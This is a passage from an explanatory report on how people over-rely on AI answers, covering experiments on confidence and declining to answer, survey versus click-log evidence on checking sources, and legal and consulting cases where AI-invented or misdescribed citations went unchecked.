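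They also did not test whether people would follow the same answers from a person. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, included human advisers in an experiment where people chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but less strongly. The two kinds of adviser seem to differ in degree, and few people would call a human adviser a system of the client's own thought.

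Theorists also disagree about where AI would fit. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, discusses a rival "System 0", which filters and arranges what people see before they begin to think, but acknowledges that this idea has not yet been tested directly. The two original systems are also disputed. Evans and Stanovich (2013) observed that criticism of such theories had grown along with their popularity, and Shaw and Nave themselves call the distinction simplistic. "Cognitive surrender" is a useful name for accepting answers without thought, whether or not the theory is right.

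### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to see whether having an AI changes how often they decline. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions incorrectly.

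In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as Google's AI Overviews do. In the other experiments, participants had to ask for it.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
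|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

News reports, such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, pair a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 per cent with a fall in accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent. The first is the largest drop in any of the experiments, while the second is an average over experiments 2 to 4 for people with no money at stake.

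Only experiment 2 measured confidence. With AI, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake. People without AI or money at stake were right 28 per cent of the time, so their confidence of 29.6 closely matched their accuracy. People with AI were about 76 per cent confident but right only 10 per cent of the time. This is a much clearer case of an AI causing overconfidence than the puzzles, where people were overconfident to begin with.

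The share of correct answers fell by well over half, so many people must have given up right answers that they knew or could have reached. If people had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", the share would have stayed the same or risen slightly.

Putting money at stake helped somewhat, but most of the problem remained. In experiment 3, people who could lose money for a mistake consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. They also gave more right answers and said "I don't know" more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this. At the rates in the table, someone in experiment 3 would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, but would lose nothing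 by answering "I don't know" to all of them.

People who have asked a reliable source are right to say "I don't know" less often. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, confidence of 76 per cent would have been too low. Participants got no feedback and saw no sources, so they had little evidence that this model was bad at film details. They may also have assumed that researchers wouldn't offer them a useless tool. Marcoccia and colleagues think that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to reply. They accept that their data cannot distinguish this from people simply trusting the AI, or from people being less reluctant to commit to an answer when they have one ready.

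AI advice can make people more confident in themselves as well as in the AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports two studies in which people wrote plans for events. In one, the researchers randomly chose which of the 300 participants received AI advice, and those who received it ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves. Because the assignment was random, the increase can be attributed to the advice.

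People don't always accept advice so readily. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research in which people gave their own judgement too much weight relative to their advisers', even when they knew how good both were. This did the most harm when the adviser was excellent. The results probably differ because people defend opinions they already hold, and few hold one about the colour of a cartoon turtle, the subject of another of the film questions. Under-reliance is therefore probably a greater risk on subjects where users already have firm views.

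### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. These probabilities often indicate which answers are doubtful, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information users miss. They showed 301 people answers with explanations from three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

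Researchers tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a perfect judge would always be more confident in the right one, while a judge who guessed would be more confident in it half the time. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of such pairs. Readers who saw the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right answer in only 59 or 60 per cent. On multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

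The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. The shortest used about nine words to give the answer and say how sure the model was. The longest were 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers succeeded with 54 per cent of pairs when explanations were long and 57 per cent when they saw only the short statement. This agrees with the finding that explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, whether or not the answers were right.

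An older experiment, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), found no such effect on what people did with the advice. In it, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions and then revised their answers after seeing advice from a GPT model. Neither a written justification nor the correctness of the advice made a significant difference to how much weight the students gave it. An explanation may therefore raise people's opinion of an answer more than it changes their decisions.

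Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They had mixed these phrases across questions, so they could later select the cases in which the phrase happened to match the probability the model gave its answer. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This method has an advantage over shading individual words because it uses the model's confidence in the whole answer.

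Even with matched wording, people did not answer more questions correctly. They could better tell which answers to doubt, but they had no better answers to replace them with. In the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Being able to check a doubtful answer against a good source would help, but the experiments offered no sources, and people answering the trivia questions were told not to look anything up.

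### From one right answer to the next question

A user who has watched a chatbot solve a calculus problem may well ask it about her tax return. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this kind of inference. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of these inferences, using questions from 79 standard tests in subjects such as law, literature and mathematics.

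For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. Few people think that knowledge of a television comedy is evidence of skill at arithmetic. When questions seemed related, people revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. A program trained on the responses estimated the chance of a revision at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

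Some of the revisions were mistaken. The model Llama 2 correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, which raised people's expectations of its moral reasoning. But it failed to identify which of two stories described something clearly wrong, stabbing a man in the heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school. It also worked out which position a footballer named Claire was playing after several players swapped places, but got a nearly identical puzzle about her teammate Alice wrong.

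Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can lead to worse results. Suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, calculus with one variable and calculus with several. A weak model can do only the arithmetic. She learns this, gives it only those questions and gets 100 right answers. A stronger model can also do calculus with several variables, but not with one. She sees it succeed at the harder kind, assumes it can do the easier kind and gives it all 300 questions. Now 100 of the 300 answers are wrong. She has also gained 100 right answers, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

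People judge an AI as they would judge a person, so its success on a hard question misleads them. A teacher who sees a student solve a hard equation can safely assume that he can solve an easy one, because students usually learn the easy ones first. But questions that are easy for people may not be easy for a language model. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 per cent of both hard and easy questions right, and its success on one question doesn't help predict its success on the next. A user who reasons like the teacher might put its chance on an easy question at 95 per cent, which is 35 points too high. If she first sees it fail an easy question, she may make the opposite mistake and never try it on hard ones. Researchers who ran an experiment with management consultants called this uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do a "jagged technological frontier".

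*Human Learning about AI* (2024), by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphael Raux, reports direct tests of this explanation. In the laboratory experiments, ChatGPT's success on maths tasks was unrelated to how difficult people find them. When predicting its performance, participants still relied heavily on how hard the tasks are for people, and they kept making this error after seeing many results. When the researchers made the AI seem less human, people were less inclined to overuse it.

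*Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024) describes an experimental design that suggests why experience can fail to correct mistaken beliefs about what AI does well. In each of about 60 maths tasks, participants choose between a human and an AI and earn a small bonus if their choice succeeds. They see how their choice performed, but not how the other would have done. If humans solve 90 per cent of easy tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones, while the AI solves 65 per cent of both, it's best to give the AI only the hard tasks. Someone who assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI may give it only the easy ones, and so never see how well it does on hard tasks.

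People can also trust an AI too little because its mistakes look strange. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes Dreyfuss and Raux's summary of a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot. Equally uninformative answers reduced trust and engagement significantly more when they were less like what a person would have said.

### How much trust carries over between tasks

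Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people do three tasks with the same simulated AI. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60 per cent at planning trips and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten items of each kind, in random order. For each item, they chose whether to use the AI's answer or their own, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

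For every 10 points higher people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who rated the AI 85 after the picture questions would therefore start trip planning with a rating 15 to 20 points higher than someone who rated it 35 after the grammar task, although the AI was equally good at planning trips for both.

If a tool has just failed at seven sentences out of ten, a user with no other information has some reason to expect less of it on other tasks, because the same company built the whole tool and the same model may perform every task. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. Carrying over a third of one's opinion is not obviously excessive. It caused errors here because the researchers had set the three accuracy rates independently of one another.

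People revised their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the evidence warranted, which is more worrying. If the results should have lowered an estimate from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, a person would typically have lowered it to about 70. These were favourable conditions, since people saw the correct answer every time. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire also expected more of the AI before they had seen it work.

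### When researchers choose the errors

All these experiments used an AI that was wrong much more often than a good current product. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, the models used by Steyvers and colleagues were wrong 37 to 50 per cent of the time, and the film adviser was nearly always wrong. In Oumi's latest test, 9 per cent of Google's Overviews were inaccurate. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their six questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. These models often answered correctly, but all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle, a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Claude named a different Toyota and cited the Internet Movie Car Database.

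How to interpret the results depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, having the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so it improved accuracy overall as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. If it had been right nine times in ten and people had responded in the same way, they would have solved 67 per cent of the puzzles. Their confidence of 77 would then have exceeded their accuracy by 10 points, half the gap among people with no AI. The behaviour that Shaw and Nave call surrender would therefore have made people more accurate and less overconfident. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that it "is not inherently irrational" and can even be the best policy.

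The threshold of 36 per cent is far lower than the three quarters in the medical quiz, mainly because people without the AI could search the web in the quiz. In the puzzle experiment, people without the AI had only their own reasoning and got fewer than half right, so those who followed bad advice had less to lose.

People would probably respond somewhat differently to a reliable AI, though. If they checked it less because it rarely failed, they would accept an even larger share of its wrong answers than the 80 per cent in the first puzzle experiment, but it would give fewer of them. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce how often people say "I don't know" by as much.

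A high error rate makes these experiments practical. If an AI makes one mistake in 50 answers, a participant who answers six questions will probably never see one, and researchers would need thousands of people to learn how they react. Raising the rate shows how people respond to mistakes, but not how often mistakes occur in ordinary use. The staged errors also may not resemble real ones. Shaw and Nave picked mistakes that people find tempting, which probably raised the share that people followed. The film answers were a model's real mistakes, but researchers chose the questions because the model would get them wrong.

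Another objection, that people had no source to open, is reasonable for the film questions, because hardly anyone could check those answers without watching the film. Participants could still have said "I don't know", so their mistake was to be so sure. The puzzles needed no source. Anyone can test the answer of 10 cents in a few seconds by adding two prices, yet people followed four fifths of the chatbot's wrong answers. Making a check quick and easy is therefore not enough if people don't think of doing it. Participants in the medical quiz had links and a search engine, and they still accepted two thirds of the wrong answers.

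An over-reliance rate from an experiment is therefore only one part of an estimate of harm. A person who accepts 80 per cent of wrong answers will accept 400 wrong ones out of 1,000 answers from an AI that is wrong half the time, and 72 from one that is wrong 9 per cent of the time. To estimate the harm, one would also need to know how many of those 72 questions the person would have got wrong without the AI, and how much harm each mistake did.

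*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is closer to ordinary life because it examines students' maths work without planting errors. It links generative AI to less time spent on problems and less lasting knowledge, and interprets this as cognitive surrender across a whole population. But a student who copies only correct answers can still learn little, so the finding doesn't show how often people accept wrong ones.

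## Surveys of users compared with records of what they click

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the questions and made sure the AI was often wrong. To learn how often people check answers to their own questions, other researchers have surveyed them or recorded which pages they open. The two methods give very different results. In one survey, a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, but in browsing records from the same year, people clicked them on 1 per cent of visits.

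### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. They asked how often people took each of seven steps to verify an answer: looking online, reviewing the AI's sources, seeing what others had said online, comparing chatbots, talking to someone they knew, talking to an expert, and asking the AI how confident it was. Of the 1,000, 39 said they never verified answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they did so sometimes.

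That group ranges from people who look something up twice a year to people who check nearly everything. Some of the seven steps are weak tests. A chatbot's rating of its own confidence is another answer from the same chatbot, though few people said they asked for one. The most common steps were looking online, reviewing the AI's sources and seeing what others had said.

Respondents gave lukewarm answers on a five-point scale, averaging 3.41 for "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.12 for not fact-checking unless the information "seems obviously false". Someone who checks only what seems obviously false will catch an absurd claim, such as advice to eat rocks, but miss a plausible error, such as a wrong date.

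In the survey, 44.7 per cent of respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and 4.6 per cent were not at all confident. Yet in the screenshot experiment a month later, other people from the same online panel could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Four in five survey respondents said they had received inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

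When asked why they double-check, 58.5 per cent of respondents said they wanted accurate information for themselves, and 52.2 per cent wanted to be accurate before sharing it with others. If these answers are true, many people consider the harm that a mistake could do to somebody else. Only 38.9 per cent said they check because a subject is important or the stakes are high, which is surprising because that is the best reason to check.

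Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 office workers. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

The first result could reflect complacency or good sense. A translator who knows that a tool handles routine letters well has less reason to check each one line by line. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how good the AI's work was, which this kind of survey can't measure. The second result may partly reflect how people see themselves, since those who rate their own skill highly may also rate their own scrutiny highly.

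### What people say about links

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the UK and the US, in June and July 2025 for its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). Just over half had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the previous week. Of these, 33 per cent said they always or often clicked the links, 37 per cent sometimes, and 28 per cent rarely or never.

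According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 4 per cent of all respondents in 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to a news source, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources". The 4 per cent is easy to misread because only 9 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that 42 per cent of those users say they always or often click through, and they make up about 4 per cent of all respondents.

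The higher figure is the relevant one for over-reliance, since people can't over-rely on answers they never see. It ranges from 26 per cent in Denmark to 56 per cent in South Korea. It also describes unusually keen readers, because people who are very interested in news are much more likely to get it from chatbots.

In the UK, the polling company Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative sample for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Publishers lose money when readers don't click, so the AOP has a reason to highlight low figures. Even so, one in four is far more than the browsing records suggest.

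People also click through to sources for reasons other than checking the answer. In the 27-market survey, 51 per cent of chatbot users who click through said they wanted more detail, 44 per cent wanted to verify the news and 43 per cent wanted to find out about the source. Respondents could give several reasons. Wanting to verify was still more common among chatbot users than among people who click through from search engines or social media.

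### What people did in March 2025

The best-known behavioural evidence is in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew, an American research organisation, used records of every web address that 900 US adults visited on their devices in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. The table shows what they did next. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

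| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

The records contained web addresses but not screenshots, so the researchers ran the searches again between 7 and 17 April to see what Google had probably shown. They saved up to three of the links in each summary and counted a click if the next address in the records matched one of them. They would have missed clicks on a fourth or fifth link, and on any link that Google had replaced by April. They could also have overcounted, because they credited a click to the summary if the page appeared both there and among the ordinary results. Even if they missed two clicks for each one they counted, people would have clicked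 a summary link on only 3 per cent of visits.

Google rejected the findings, saying that the method was flawed and that the searches did not represent its traffic. Thubron notes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* that the company has long maintained that its Overviews do not take clicks away from websites.

This objection is partly sound, because pages with and without a summary come from different kinds of searches. Google showed a summary for 8 per cent of searches of one or two words and 53 per cent of those with ten or more. Someone who types "facebook" wants the site and will click the first result, but someone who types "how long do you boil an egg for soft yolk" may need only a number.

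Differences in search length alone could make people appear to click less when a summary is shown. Suppose people make 1,000 short searches and 1,000 long ones, and summaries appear on 8 per cent of the short searches and 53 per cent of the long ones. Suppose also that summaries have no effect on clicking, and that people open an ordinary result after 20 per cent of short searches and 6 per cent of long ones. People would then click a result after about 48 of the 610 searches with a summary (8 per cent) and about 212 of the 1,390 without one (15 per cent).

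Those are the percentages in the table, even though the summaries in this example had no effect on clicks. The drop from 15 to 8 per cent therefore can't be taken as the effect of the summaries. I chose the click rates to produce this result, so the example doesn't show that summaries have no effect in general, and a ready answer probably does save some people a click.

The 1 per cent figure does not have this problem, because it describes what people did when a summary was there and does not depend on a comparison with other searches. It may have changed since, as Google announced more visible links in May 2026 and people have had more time to get used to summaries. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of US adults now see them at least sometimes.

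Publishers' records are more recent but are weaker evidence of whether people check sources. According to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025. AI answers may have caused much of this, but the fall in total traffic doesn't isolate their effect. Most of the lost visitors also presumably wanted to read a story rather than check a summary against it.

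### Students who had to judge accuracy

In a small study by Ouyang and Narechania, 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and had to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, whereas people using Google may not care whether an answer is exactly right. The researchers gave the students no instructions about references. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, with a hover rate of about 22 per cent and a click rate of about 12 per cent. Their satisfaction with the chatbots was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for Qwen, whose references had scored lowest for accuracy.

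The paper does not make clear whether these rates are shares of answers or of links. If 12 per cent is a share of answers, the students opened a source for about one answer in eight. If it is a share of links, they opened about one source per answer, since ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, and that would be fairly diligent.

Ouyang and Narechania favour the more pessimistic explanation, that students judged answers by how plausible they seemed. They may be right, but one question was why leaves change colour in the fall, and students may have remembered the answer from school. The study also had only 12 participants, so one or two who clicked often could change the rates considerably. It suggests that even people asked to judge accuracy leave most links unopened, which agrees with the larger experiments.

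### Why the answers and the records differ

Even if the third of people who say they always or often click made all the clicks in the browsing records, they would be clicking on only about 3 per cent of the summaries they see, which is not often. The comparison is rough because the survey covered six countries and the records only one. The records also count searches, not people, so frequent searchers influence the result much more than occasional ones.

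Some respondents may have been thinking of any link on the results page, not just those in the summary. People clicked either kind of link on 9 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. If the same third of people made all of those clicks, they would have clicked on 27 per cent of their visits, which some might well describe as often. A vague memory of having clicked something could therefore explain much of the gap between survey answers and click records.

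In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the institute's 2026 survey report, gives two further reasons for caution: people may not remember what they did, and they may give the answer they think makes them look good. People probably remember the times they clicked better than the times they didn't. Someone may remember opening a medical page because it worried her, but not the forty summaries she glanced at that week.

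Forgetting is not the whole explanation, though. In the medical quiz, people overstated their use of the links only minutes after answering the questions. Some may have wanted to seem careful, and others may have counted reading a link's title as using it.

That experiment compared what the same people said and did on the same questions, so it gives the cleanest estimate of how much people exaggerate, roughly a factor of two. The gap between the Reuters survey and the browsing records is several times larger, so most of it probably comes from the survey and the records measuring different things rather than from dishonesty.

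### How "sometimes" can be true

The share of people who say in surveys that they check sources can be much higher than the share of answers checked in browsing records, because a small chance of checking each answer adds up over many answers. About 58 per cent of the 900 people in Pew Research Center's records saw at least one AI summary in March 2025. They made 12,593 searches that produced summaries, or about 24 each. At that rate, someone with a 1 in 100 chance of opening a cited page for each answer would do so about three times a year, and would have a 94 per cent chance of doing so at least once in the year.

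She could truthfully say in a survey that she verifies AI answers some of the time. The 94 per cent is close to the figure in Warren and colleagues' survey only by coincidence, as that survey was about chatbots and counted other ways of checking. The example shows that nearly all answers could go unchecked even if nearly everyone checks sometimes.

Real people probably differ more than this, as they did in the experiment that logged web pages. If 1 person in 50 opened a source for half of the summaries they saw, and everyone else opened none, the overall rate would also be 1 per cent. The two situations need different remedies, because a reminder might help people who check occasionally but is less likely to influence those who never do.

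Asking users to choose words such as "often" is a poor way to measure how frequently they open sources. It would be better to ask whether they opened a source for the last AI answer they read. They are more likely to remember a single recent answer, and the share who say yes would estimate the share of answers for which users open a source, which is what the browsing records measure. Some who had not opened one would still say yes to look careful.

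### What an unopened link shows

Leaving a link unopened is often harmless. If a person asks how to spell "accommodate", a wrong answer would matter little, and she may recognise the right one as soon as she sees it. The browsing records also don't show what anyone did with an answer.

People may also check a summary without using its links. After about 65 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, they searched again or went to a different site. Some of those searches will have been attempts to test the answer, and others will have been unrelated to it. The 26 per cent of visits that ended a session are also ambiguous, because the researchers counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds. That group would include a person who switched to a chatbot app to ask the same question.

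An unopened link is evidence of what people wanted from the AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a survey in nine countries in which 64 per cent chose a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, while 21 per cent said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Among those who used AI to answer factual questions, 75 per cent trusted the answers. People who use a tool to save time will be reluctant to spend that time opening its sources, especially if they already trust it.

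A low click rate doesn't by itself mean that people check too little. Suppose only 1 search in 50 has enough at stake to be worth checking. The ideal rate would then be 2 per cent, and a user who clicks on 1 per cent might be checking half of the answers that matter, or might be clicking on celebrity stories and checking none of them. Respondents in the 2025 Reuters Institute survey said they were more likely to verify answers about health and politics, which would be sensible. To find out whether they do, researchers would need records that separate searches by subject and show which answers were wrong.

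There is still reason for concern because mistakes add up as people see more answers. At the 9 per cent error rate that Oumi found in February 2026, someone who sees 24 summaries a month would get about two inaccurate ones. If she opens links in 1 per cent of summaries, and is no more likely to do so when they are wrong, she would open a source for an inaccurate summary about once every four years. Most of the mistakes will not matter, but if 1 in 50 were serious, she would see a serious one about every two years, and 100 million people like her would see a total of about 50 million a year.

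These calculations apply an error rate from one set of questions to another, so they are only rough estimates. They also count all the mistakes people see, whether or not they accept them.

The Decoder reports that Google has argued in a legal dispute over its Overviews that people can simply verify the source. They usually can, but checking sources on 1 per cent of visits will stop few errors unless people mainly check the answers that are wrong. Participants in the logged experiment showed no such tendency, at least for trivia questions.

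### Doubt inside a conversation

Chatbot users can express doubt without opening a source, for instance by asking how the chatbot reached a figure. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for this kind of behaviour in 9,830 conversations from January 2026 for its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). In 85.7 per cent of them, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. That figure includes requests for a shorter version or a different tone, so it doesn't measure how often users checked answers.

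When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a working program, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning than in other conversations, and 5.2 points less likely to point out that it lacked relevant information. A polished result may discourage questions, as a fluent explanation does. But users can also check the result in ways the conversation doesn't record, such as running a program or comparing a draft report with their own files.

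## Cases from courts and consulting

Court judgments contain some of the fullest accounts of how trained people come to pass on an AI's errors. The other side in a lawsuit has good reason to look for mistakes, and a judge can order a lawyer to explain why an answer went unchecked, which surveys and click logs seldom show. In some cases the AI invented a source, which anyone could have discovered by looking it up, while in others it misdescribed a real source, which someone had to read to notice the error.

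### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, one of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for the reply, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The case, which led to the Southern District of New York's sanctions order *Mata v Avianca* (2023), is the first well-known one of this kind.

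The lawyer's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, but he did search for one of the decisions. When he couldn't find it, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get, so the failed search didn't lead him to realize that the case was invented.

Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases that Mata's lawyers had cited, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They filed texts of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written. According to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, ChatGPT had told them that the decisions "indeed exist" and were in the main legal databases. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of rulings on such filings, that the penalty was partly for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

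### *Ayinde v Haringey*

Frederick Ayinde took the London Borough of Haringey to court for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister cited five cases that do not exist. The reference number for one of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. The National Archives publishes English judgments online for free, so searching for the number there would have exposed the fake within a minute.

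The same document misdescribed a real source. The barrister wrote that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but under the Act the council "may" do so. Someone who looked up the section would find the right Act and subject, but would still have to notice the word "may", which gives the council a choice rather than a duty.

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the barrister, the solicitor who instructed her and the paralegal he supervised could all have caught the fake cases, but the council's lawyers caught them when they tried to look them up. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that Ayinde's solicitors dismissed the problem as "minor citation errors" and "cosmetic errors". The judge, Ritchie (2025), made the legal team pay some of the costs and referred them to their regulators,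 but could not establish that AI was to blame.

The barrister said she had copied the fake case *El Gendi* from her own list of cases. She later denied using generative AI, but accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in her web search results without realising what they were. At a second hearing, Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used generative AI and denied it. The court did not begin contempt proceedings. *Ayinde* is the leading English case on unchecked AI research, but nobody has shown that the barrister believed an AI's answer.

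A second case in the same judgment is clearer evidence of over-reliance. In Hamad Al-Haroun's lawsuit against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the argument. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, using AI tools among other sources, and had complete confidence in it. His solicitor used it without checking it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

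### *United States v. Farris*

Legal AI tools that search a database of real cases are less likely to invent cases, but they can still get real ones wrong. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit describes such errors in detail.

John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences in Kentucky and was appealing because his sentence had been lengthened on the ground that he had led others. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload the court papers to CoCounsel, the AI tool of the legal database Westlaw, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours.

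The brief attributed three quotations to three real sources that do not contain them. It also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, which the brief also cited, the court did overturn an increase, but on a point about counting that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he was a director and supervisor, but the brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that he supervised anyone.

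Looking up the citations would not have exposed these errors. The reference for *Washington* leads to a real decision by the right court on the right subject. Searching the decision for the quoted words would have shown in seconds that they were missing. Someone had to read the part of the decision containing the ruling to discover that the brief had the outcome backwards.

The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found the errors when they compared the brief with the cases, two of which their own court had decided. Few people who read an AI answer know its sources that well or have a professional reason to read through them.

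The lawyer took full responsibility. He had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice, and he said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never used it this way for an appeal. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the officials who handle lawyer discipline. Farris, who had no way of checking the lawyer's work himself, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

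### The Deloitte report

No opposing lawyer checks a consultant's report for faults. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) values the contract at A$439,000, or US$290,000.

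City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes how Deloitte's report of 4 July 2025 cited works that do not exist. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have discovered this by checking a library catalogue. An academic, Christopher Rudge, noticed the errors after publication, and a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* raised them with the department.

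Emails that DEWR later released show that a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* include a second query from the journalist, on 27 August, about the court cases in the report. Besides citing invented sources, the report attributed a quotation to a real Federal Court decision that does not contain it.

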